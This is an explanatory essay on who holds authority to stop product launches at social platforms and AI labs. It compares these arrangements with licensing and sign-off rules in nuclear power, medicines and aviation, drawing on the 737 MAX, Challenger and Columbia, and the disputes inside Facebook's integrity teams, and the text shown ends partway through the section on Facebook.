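# Who can stop a launch: the authority of safety teams at social platforms and AI labs

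## What authority over a launch consists of

Launch authority is the recognised power to decide whether and when a company releases a product or model. At most technology companies it belongs to the people who build and sell the product, from the product manager up to the chief executive, who has the final say. These companies also employ staff to find what could go wrong. At social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on abuse, harmful content and user protection. At AI labs, which develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), safety staff test what harm a new model could do, through misuse or on its own, and design safeguards against it.

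Some safety teams can only write a memo about a launch, while others can block it until they are satisfied, and a company may call either arrangement "safety review". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "control" only for people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The right to warn, audit or publish a report does not count as control under this definition.

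### From idea to release

A feature on a social platform usually starts as a proposal from a product team. Engineers write the code, colleagues review it, automated tests run on it, and the company often switches the feature on for a small share of users before it goes to everyone. Large organisations make many such changes. In *Implementing technology change*, its review of software changes at UK financial firms, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counted over a million in 2019, or about 35,000 per firm. No specialist could read them all, so companies sort them. Routine changes need only a colleague's approval, while changes labelled major go to a committee, often called a change advisory board. Whoever does the sorting therefore decides which changes get closer scrutiny. If a product team can judge for itself that its feature needs no safety review, the reviewers may never hear of it.

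An AI model goes through a longer process. The developer trains it on very large amounts of data, trains it further to shape its behaviour, and evaluates what it can do. The developer then combines the model with other components to make something people can use, a stage called system integration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. It also separates deployment, which puts such a system to use, from model release, which gives others access to the model itself, either as a downloadable file of parameters or through the company's own servers. The form of release matters to safety staff because a company can add filters to a model on its own servers, or withdraw it, but can do neither once others have downloaded the file.

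Safety staff can get involved at nearly every stage. They can object to training data, run the evaluations, hire outside experts to attack the model (red-teaming), specify safeguards during integration, or ask for a limited release first, as Anthropic chose for its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Many labs also publish a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs before development or release continues. But a formal right to object often covers only the release. By then, staff may have used the model inside the company for weeks (internal deployment), and the sales team may have a launch date. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want a record of the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

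### Five degrees of authority

The weakest position is *advice*. Safety staff give an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore without giving a reason. Outside evaluators of AI models are mostly in this position.

A *right to escalate* lets safety staff take a disagreement with the product team to someone more senior, such as the chief executive or the board of directors, who makes the decision. Unless the launch is put on hold, or each step of the escalation at least has a time limit, the product can be in use before the complaint reaches anyone who could act on it.

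*Sign-off that an executive can overrule* reverses the default. A sign-off is an approval that the organisation's own rules or the law require before a launch, so the product does not launch until the safety reviewer agrees or an executive overrules them. The executive can still launch the product, but must act to do so, and other people may see it.

A *veto* is a refusal that nobody in the product or commercial line of command can overrule. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a company cannot formally create one internally, because whoever runs the company keeps the right to reverse what the people below them decide. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) similarly concludes that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of a board inside the company legally binding. The people at the top can still promise to respect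 a veto and have reasons to keep that promise. Baker and colleagues call this informal delegation, through "relational contracts" that hold because both sides gain from keeping them. A chief executive may let a refusal stand even if she thinks it mistaken, because overruling it once would show everyone that the veto was never real. A committee of directors outside the commercial line can make a veto more secure, as long as the directors keep their seats.

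A *licence* is imposed from outside the company. A public authority must approve the product before launch, and a company that launches without approval breaks the law. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all have legal sign-offs of some kind. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, also comes from outside but applies later. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that, for models anyone can download, courts cannot enforce liability rules before deployment, so only regulation can compel a company to comply before release.

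A person's authority may vary by subject, so that they can veto a launch over privacy, for example, but only give an opinion on other matters. Their authority in practice can also differ from what the organisation's rules give them.

### Four questions

Titles and organisation charts rarely settle which degree somebody holds. American prosecutors face a similar problem when they judge whether a company's legal compliance staff had real power, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them what to look into. They ask whom the compliance function reports to, whether its head has other roles in the company, who reviews its performance, and whether it has had requests for resources turned down. They also ask whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because of its concerns. Four questions do the same work for launches:

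1. Who makes the final decision?
2. Who can overrule it, and does a record of that exist?
3. Who appoints, pays and removes the person who holds the authority?
4. Has anyone used it?

A company should be able to name the person who decides on a launch, or a body with a known membership that does. This is less common than it sounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores labs' published policies. It gave the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 90% for having a risk committee at management level, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead, and 0% for naming an owner for each risk. The rules can require G42 to restrict a model's deployment without making clear who must ensure that this happens.

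Unless a safety team can veto a launch or must license it, others can legitimately overrule the team, but if the decision is recorded, the person who made it must later explain it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning and keep the names of the people who raised it confidential, so that a junior employee can object safely. They also warn that if a company logs an objection only after the decision, the log proves only that somebody heard it.

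Whether a reviewer's authority would last under pressure depends partly on who appoints them and how they are paid. If their bonus depends on the launch, or the head of product can dismiss them, they may have a clear right to refuse sign-off but could lose their bonus or job by using it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that if nobody has used or tested a power to stop, it is "a claim, not a fact". In the FCA's sample of firms, change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, against 1.6% of changes overall, so there were problems to catch. The FCA suggested that many boards did more to keep changes in order, like flight control, than to check them. Still, a count of refusals is hard to interpret. Many refusals may mean alert reviewers or careless product teams, and none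 may mean that teams fix their products before anyone has to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A company's safety staff propose a two-week test of a product that is ready to launch. The delay would cost the company $2 million in revenue that it would never recover. The staff estimate that the product has a 2% chance of causing a $300 million harm without the test and a 1% chance with it, because the test would probably expose a fault that engineers could then fix. The company would bear a third of any harm, through compensation, fines and lost customers, and everyone else would bear the rest.

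| | Everyone, company included | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the test | $6 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm with the test | $3 million | $1 million |
| Saving from the test | $3 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the delay | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result of waiting | gain of $1 million | loss of $1 million |

The company launches even though waiting is better overall, and nobody in the story is reckless or has the arithmetic wrong. Waiting would save $3 million in harm but cost the company $2 million, so it would wait only if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

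Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. One reason to expect it here is that the victims may never have been customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that a harm may be too diffuse to pin on one company, or too large for the company and its insurers to cover. For example, a firm with only $100 million can pay for at most a third of a $300 million disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this for firms that deploy AI agents. In the model, each firm weighs revenue against the cost of checking and the liability it actually faces, and as that liability approaches zero, spending on checks falls towards the minimum feasible.

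If the safety staff can only advise, they recommend the test, the head of product compares $1 million with $2 million, and the product launches. If they can escalate, they take the same figures to the chief executive. That would help if the head of product had overlooked a cost that falls elsewhere in the company, but the $1 million already includes every loss the company would suffer, so the chief executive makes the same decision.

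If the launch needs the safety lead's sign-off, she refuses and the chief executive overrules her. But suppose a written override would count against the company in court and raise its share of the harm from a third to three-quarters. The test would then save the company itself $2.25 million, so the chief executive would wait instead of overruling her.

How someone uses a veto depends on what they have a duty to protect. A holder whose duty is to the company calculates the same $1 million and approves the launch. A holder with a duty to the public compares $3 million with $2 million and refuses, at an expected cost to the company of $1 million. If that happens often, the company has a standing reason to narrow the holder's remit or find someone more agreeable, so it matters who can appoint and remove the holder. A regulator who issues licences also compares $3 million with $2 million, but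 the company cannot replace the regulator. An internal reviewer and an outside regulator can therefore reach different decisions from the same evidence because they count different losses.

They may also disagree about the evidence. Suppose the company believes that the risk is 0.5% and that the test would halve it. The whole saving then shrinks to $750,000, and the company would launch even if it had to pay for all the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this situation, assuming that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Taxes based on expected or actual harm then generally fail to produce the right amount of testing. Two-stage approval does better. The regulator either permits the launch or requires a trial on a limited number of users, and after the trial decides whether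 the product may go to everyone. This result assumes that the regulator uses society's estimate of the risk, but a real regulator may be too cautious or too trusting.

The example also favors the safety staff by counting only the company's $2 million as the cost of waiting, though users lose something too when a useful product arrives late. If they lose more than $1 million, launching at once is better overall, and a regulator who looks only at harm will wrongly favor waiting.

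### For and against a strong gate

The case for a strong gate (a sign-off that is hard to overrule, a veto or a licence) starts from that gap between private and public losses. More careful managers would not close it, because even a well-run company launches too early when it follows its own interests. Payment after the event works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, and it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A gate also fixes the terms of the decision in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the rule by which stock exchanges halt trading at a level set while everyone was calm. A gate's value depends on the size of the harm to outsiders. In the model of *Both eyes open* (2023), private regulators whom the government rewards for vigilance do significantly better for society once that harm is large, for example a fifth of the benefit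 of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible. Where the risks are small beside that benefit, a market of private regulators seems unnecessary. There is also some practical evidence, though only a correlation, from the FCA's sample, where firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had a lower proportion of incidents from their software changes.

Requiring approval from outside the product team can delay launches and make the team less careful. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and that the researchers found no evidence linking more formal outside review to fewer failures. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they fail. Reviewers far from the work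 may not understand what they are approving. A product team that expects someone else to catch its mistakes has less reason to look for them, while the reviewers can say that they judged only what they saw, so after an accident each can blame the other. DORA recommends that colleagues review one another's work during development, with automated tests to find faults early. However, its evidence concerns ordinary software changes, most of which a team can reverse within hours, and it measures software failures, not injuries to outsiders. DORA also leaves senior boards a part in decisions that trade time-to-market against business risk, and a contested launch usually involves such a decision.

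## Who can stop a launch in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, the law requires a licence. It also gives particular employees a duty to check the work of the company that pays them, and gives some of them the power to refuse it. Safety staff at technology companies similarly check their employer's work, but usually without legal backing.

### Nuclear power

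The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States, and applicants must describe how they will assure the quality of the plant. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations usually called Appendix B, sets out eighteen criteria for doing so. Criterion I requires that quality assurance staff have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management that can guarantee this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever runs the quality programme at a site must also have direct access to the managers needed to make it work.

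Criterion I does not give quality staff a veto. They can find a fault, recommend a remedy and check the repair, but the criterion does not expressly let them stop the job, and a senior manager can listen to them and disagree. They do have a right to escalate, through a reporting line that the company may not weaken to suit the budget. The criterion also lets the company choose its own organisational structure and does not define "sufficient".

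Criterion X, on inspection, provides a firmer check. A company's plans may include hold points, where work stops until a designated representative has witnessed or inspected it and agreed that it may continue. Appendix B does not set where these points fall, but once the plans include one, that consent is required. Other criteria bar people from checking their own work. Engineers may not verify their own designs, although a colleague from the same organisation may do so. Inspectors may not inspect work they did themselves, and the inspection record must identify the inspector.

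These rules did not protect the inspectors at the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio. In 1981 NRC investigators found serious failures in the plant's quality programme, including harassment of quality inspectors. Although the inspectors had formal authority throughout, safety-related construction stopped only when the NRC halted it in November 1982, when the plant was nearly complete. The owners later converted the plant to burn coal.

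A July 2026 draft rule from the NRC would let applicants who repeat an already built and operated design follow a shorter set of criteria, called Appendix T. Appendix T would require "sufficient authority and freedom from line management" for independent assessment teams, but it has no clause on cost and schedule. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that the change would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". There is a fair case for the shorter criteria, since a proven design leaves fewer surprises for reviewers to find. But a second plant can still have bad welds, and a builder who is running late has the same reason to overlook them.

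### Medicines

American drug factories must have a quality control unit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished materials and finished drugs, including those that another company makes under contract. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Appendix B does not grant the power to reject as directly.

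An executive could order staff to ship a rejected batch, but federal law treats a drug made in breach of these rules as adulterated, and selling it is a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a manager who had the power to prevent such a violation can be guilty even without knowing about it. An executive who overrules the quality unit risks a personal conviction as well as a loss to the company. That is a stronger reason to listen than the written override in the previous section's example.

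The unit's power still depends on the company setting it up properly. FDAnews published an inspection finding about a manufacturer whose written procedure left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream and approved its manufacturing records.

In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of a drug before the company may sell, supply or export it (European Commission, *Annex 16*, 2015). Until then the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer followed good manufacturing practice and the terms of the drug's marketing authorisation, and records the certification in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years.

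The Qualified Person must personally make sure that the manufacturing licence permits certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the register is complete. One person cannot repeat every test, so trained staff or contractors may handle 21 other tasks, such as auditing suppliers and comparing test results with the specification. The Qualified Person remains responsible for these tasks and needs continuing reason to trust the company's quality system.

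The rules also limit when a Qualified Person may certify a batch after something unexpected happens during manufacture. The batch must still meet the registered specifications, and a risk assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. The Qualified Person therefore has no power to certify a batch that failed its specification, even if a sales director wants to ship it.

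The Qualified Person has weaker protection against the employer. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes the Qualified Person responsible "without prejudice to his relationship" with the manufacturer, which leaves the employment contract as it was. It requires member states to enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and allows them to suspend a Qualified Person once disciplinary proceedings begin. These sanctions punish signing too easily but do little for someone who loses a job by refusing to sign. However, the company gains less than it might seem from dismissing a Qualified Person who refuses, because a replacement would have the same duty and the company can sell nothing without a certificate.

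A regulator, not the quality unit or the Qualified Person, decides whether a drug should be on the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a new drug safe and effective before the company can sell it, and in the EU the company needs a marketing authorisation. The regulator weighs benefit against harm once, using trial data, and the company's staff then check that every batch matches the approved product.

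In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in. The committee can compare patients on the new drug with the control group, while the company running the trial cannot. The FDA's 2006 guidance describes these committees as advisers, and the company usually decides whether to stop, but the committee's advice can be enough to end a trial. In December 2006 the committee for Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it, against 51 in the comparison group, and Pfizer ended the trial almost at once. Such advice is hard to ignore because the committee has evidence that the company lacks, and a company that continued after such a warning would struggle to defend itself in court.

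American law gives ethics committees, which it calls institutional review boards, one of the few real vetoes that it places inside an institution. The officials of a hospital or university cannot approve a study that the board has refused, though they can reject one that it has approved.

### Aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for a new aircraft design before an airline can put it into service. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. Engineers then carry out analyses and tests, and for each requirement someone makes a "finding of compliance", a formal judgment that the evidence is good enough. The FAA grants the certificate once the findings are complete and it knows of no feature that makes the aircraft unsafe. Each new aircraft also needs its own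 airworthiness certificate.

The FAA delegates most of these findings to private individuals, which Congress has long allowed because the agency could never employ enough specialists to check each part of an airliner. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported to FAA specialists. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing joined in 2009. Boeing then ran the unit that made the findings, and the engineers reported to the FAA through company managers. The rules required Boeing to give members of the unit enough authority and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. Still, a Boeing manager might decide the pay of an engineer who was judging a design on the government's behalf.

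Supporters of delegation reasonably argue that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and that an outside inspector with less knowledge may unknowingly approve a bad design. Delegation also lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the FAA must first identify those parts of a design, and for that it depends partly on the manufacturer.

Day-to-day flying has a simpler arrangement. At scheduled American airlines, a dispatcher on the ground plans each flight with the captain. Federal rules make the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing it, and they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If either later concludes that the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it. The airline employs both of them, but each holds a personal FAA certificate and can lose it for signing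 a release they should have refused. A refusal usually leads only to a delay or one cancelled flight, whereas a refusal during certification can hold up a whole aircraft programme.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of an older airliner, with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

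Boeing employees acting for the FAA made many of the important findings in the certification of the 737 MAX. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA at first kept some flight-control work, but later let Boeing's unit approve the safety assessment that covered the MCAS software. During development Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the nose. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

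In its assessment, Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within about four seconds. On that basis it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the rules then allowed the software to depend on a single sensor. The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in its final report of September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had needed more than ten seconds and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of this and did not tell the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer also asked colleagues whether one faulty sensor could trigger the software.

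The committee found strong commercial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator, so a finding that led to simulator training would have cost the company a great deal. A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016, during the MAX's certification. Of the delegated employees who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. The survey recorded perceptions and does not show that anyone signed a false finding. But an employee who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to use the legal right to refuse a signature, which would make that right less effective.

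The FAA also contributed to the failure. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It left the aircraft in service, expecting that a warning to pilots would reduce the risk until Boeing changed the software. It grounded the MAX only on 13 March 2019, after China and many other countries had done so.

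In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, concluded that a high level of delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. It found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. The House committee put more weight on the conflict of interest built into the delegation scheme. If the problem was ignorance, the FAA needs more engineers and fuller disclosure. Those changes would not fix a conflict of interest, because better-informed officials would still be relying on people whose careers Boeing controlled.

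The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's delegated unit. It forbids supervisors to harass or threaten these members and protects their right to speak directly to FAA staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on certain new or critical features.

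The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after reviewing thousands of pages of Boeing documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, and the panel thought the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference. Three years after the law, though, Boeing could still retaliate against an employee for a refusal, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom it lays off first.

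### Challenger and Columbia

Spaceflight had faced the same problem earlier, without the safeguard of an outside licence. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not work in the near-freezing temperatures forecast. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one objected that the engineers were inventing new launch criteria the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to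 launch did not know of the engineers' objection.

In January 2003 foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when normally somebody should have had to prove that it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This recommendation goes further than Criterion I, which asks only for sufficient independence and leaves the company to fund its own quality staff.

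NASA gave its technical and safety officers more authority, but the administrator kept the final say. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to support launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again come loose. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, but one safe flight is little evidence about a small risk, so it does not settle whether he was right. Unlike in the 1986 Challenger launch, the person who made the decision had heard the objection and openly took responsibility for the risk.

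### When sign-off has held

Most of the well-documented cases are failures, because a successful refusal leaves no accident to investigate. Dispatchers cancel flights and quality units reject batches without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Comparing the documented cases therefore gives only a rough idea of what keeps a refusal from being overruled.

A legal duty helps staff resist pressure because it makes giving in illegal. A drug executive who wants a Qualified Person to certify a failed batch is asking them to break the law, whereas Thiokol's managers could withdraw their engineers' objection without breaking it. Duty alone is not enough, however. Boeing's delegated staff had a legal duty, but they also needed to learn about the relevant evidence and feel safe passing it on.

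Protection from removal is the least developed of the conditions. American law forbids nuclear companies to punish employees who raise safety concerns, but an employee who is punished must spend time and money pursuing a complaint with the Department of Labor. The rule for dispatchers works better in one respect, because an airline needs a dispatcher's signature for every flight. If it fires a dispatcher who refuses to sign, a colleague faces the same decision and the same personal risk. Boeing, by contrast, could choose who joined its delegated unit until the 2020 law required FAA approval.

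Refusing a launch is easier when the tests are agreed in advance, because nobody has to win an argument under a deadline. A Qualified Person checks a batch against specifications that the regulator accepted before the factory made it, and Appendix B requires written acceptance criteria for work that affects quality. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to argue for a temperature limit on the eve of the launch, with incomplete data. But tests written in advance catch only the dangers people thought of. MCAS, for example, passed an assessment that relied on a wrong assumption about pilots. This weakness matters for proposals to copy these rules for AI, where developers and governments have yet to agree on many of the tests.

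An outside body has to check the people who sign off on a launch and be able to take back their authority. The FAA, for example, stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

The nuclear regulator's capacity is now in question. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. According to The Vanguard USA's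 *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published in November 2026 would end the committee's automatic review of licence renewals and its right to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that this concentrates the committee's expertise on new and significant safety issues. Applicants will still need a licence, but an agency with fewer experienced reviewers will have to rely more on what the companies' own quality staff report.

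## Safety teams at social platforms up to 2020

Up to 2020, social platforms needed no licence to launch a feature, and no law gave their staff the power to refuse a launch, as a flight dispatcher or a Qualified Person can refuse a flight or a batch of medicine. The main exception was at Facebook, where a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required privacy reviews of new products. Otherwise, safety staff had only the authority their managers gave them. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Facebook, because its employees leaked many internal documents. These leaks are biased towards disputes that safety staff lost, since employees are less likely to write about the ones they won.

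### Growth teams and integrity teams

Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising, which depended on users' attention. Product managers therefore worked to increase measures of use, such as how many people opened the app each day and how much they commented and shared. A change that raised these measures in a trial had a strong case for launch. *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo* (Bronner) quotes a defence of growth by Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, who wrote that "maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools", and then "And still we connect people." Bosworth said in 2018 that he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it, and had wanted to start an argument.

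Facebook called much of its trust and safety work "integrity". In 2017 it created integrity teams to reduce fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts. One of their main measures was prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules. A growth team and an integrity team, each pursuing its own targets, could in good faith want opposite changes to News Feed, the ranked stream of posts where users spent most of their time.

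YouTube had a similar conflict. In 2012 its managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that one employee had proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that fell just short of breaking its hate speech rules, and that managers had discouraged this and similar ideas. YouTube began recommending fewer borderline videos in January 2019, and by December it claimed that Americans were spending 70% less time watching them through recommendations from channels they had not subscribed to. The employee's idea was workable, but the company adopted it only after years and considerable outside criticism.

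### Safety as a cost

Frances Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team who later gave thousands of internal documents to Congress and the press. She told the British Parliament that people inside Facebook saw safety as "a cost centre, not a growth centre", meaning a department that spends money and brings in none (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

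Experiments can make safety changes hard to launch because they measure lost usage more easily than prevented harm. If an integrity team proposes to slow the spread of shared posts, a test shows within days how much less people use the site, and some other team will miss its target. Preventing harm may not count toward any team's target. Each proposal then looks like a loss, even if the proposals together would be worthwhile. Haugen said that Facebook would not add friction to resharing because it did not want sessions, and therefore revenue, to fall by 1%. She had repeatedly told managers that critical teams were short of staff, and they had replied that Facebook achieved "unimaginable things with far fewer resources" than anyone would expect.

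Facebook responded by citing its spending. Three days after Haugen testified, Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that the company had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, would spend $5 billion in 2021, and had 40,000 employees on the work. The company's vice president for integrity had put the number of employees at more than 35,000 the year before (Rosen 2020, *Investments to Fight Polarization*). The committee's chair replied that Facebook's revenue over the same period was roughly $275 billion. By that figure, the spending was a little under 5% of revenue.

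These large sums measure how much work the company did, but they don't show who could stop a launch. The chair also asked Davis about that. She described decisions as collaborative, and when he asked who was ultimately responsible, she said that Facebook was "a company filled with experts" who made the decisions together. The leaked documents are clearer, because the hardest disputes in them end with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

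Davis said that Facebook had no business interest in giving people bad or unsafe experiences, and Haugen cited the company's own research finding that people who have them are less likely to stay. Both points support a decent objection to the cost-center argument, that safety is good for business. But users leave gradually over years, while a product team runs a test for a few weeks, so the team sees the drawbacks of a safety measure long before the benefits. Harm to people outside the platform may never cause it to lose a user.

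### "Eat Your Veggies"

By 2016, Facebook researchers had evidence that the site's recommendations did harm. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes a presentation from that year about large German political groups, more than a third of which contained extremist content. Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

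Over the next two years the integrity teams and a task force called Common Ground proposed remedies, with the support of Chris Cox, the chief product officer. For instance, Common Ground wanted to suggest a wider range of groups to each user, and to let moderators move an argument about vaccines from a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. Its members warned that some of their proposals were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance".

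Before launching a significant change to ranking, Facebook's integrity staff needed approval from engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed this review "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, they set out their views for Mark Zuckerberg. Disapproval from Joel Kaplan's policy team or the communications department could end a project. The policy team's reviews stopped a system for classifying extremely polarised content, and the approval process also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

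Lindsey Shepard, a former product marketing director who helped set up the review, said it came from a reasonable concern that engineers used to autonomy might have overreacted to the 2016 election and might let their own politics influence what billions of people saw. Kaplan said he had approved some changes and had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the others. He also had a political problem to manage. Integrity staff had found more hyperpartisan publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative pages more.

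Rosen, by contrast, said that Facebook designed the review to vet new products before they shipped, in response to criticism that technology companies did too little to foresee misuse of their products. If so, it should have caught risky growth features as well as integrity proposals. But Rosen named no growth feature that it had stopped, and the cases the *Journal* found were all attempts to make the site less divisive.

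The best-documented case is a proposal called Sparing Sharing. Facebook's engagement measures gave somebody who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts far more influence over what spread than somebody who interacted with 15. These hyperactive accounts were more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, wanted to reduce their influence, partly to defend against organised manipulation.

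People familiar with the discussion said that Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a lot to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who approved the change with its weighting cut by 80% and asked staff not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year.

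So an integrity team could escalate a dispute and win a concession. Facebook also launched weaker versions of other proposals, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. But in September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox, the integrity staff's most senior advocate, left some months later over a different disagreement.

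### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt News Feed around a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) describes the points system behind it. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

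Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100 points and a post with ten long comments scored 300. The score did not depend on whether the comments were kind. Haugen said that until November 2020 an interaction could count as meaningful even if it was bullying or hate speech.

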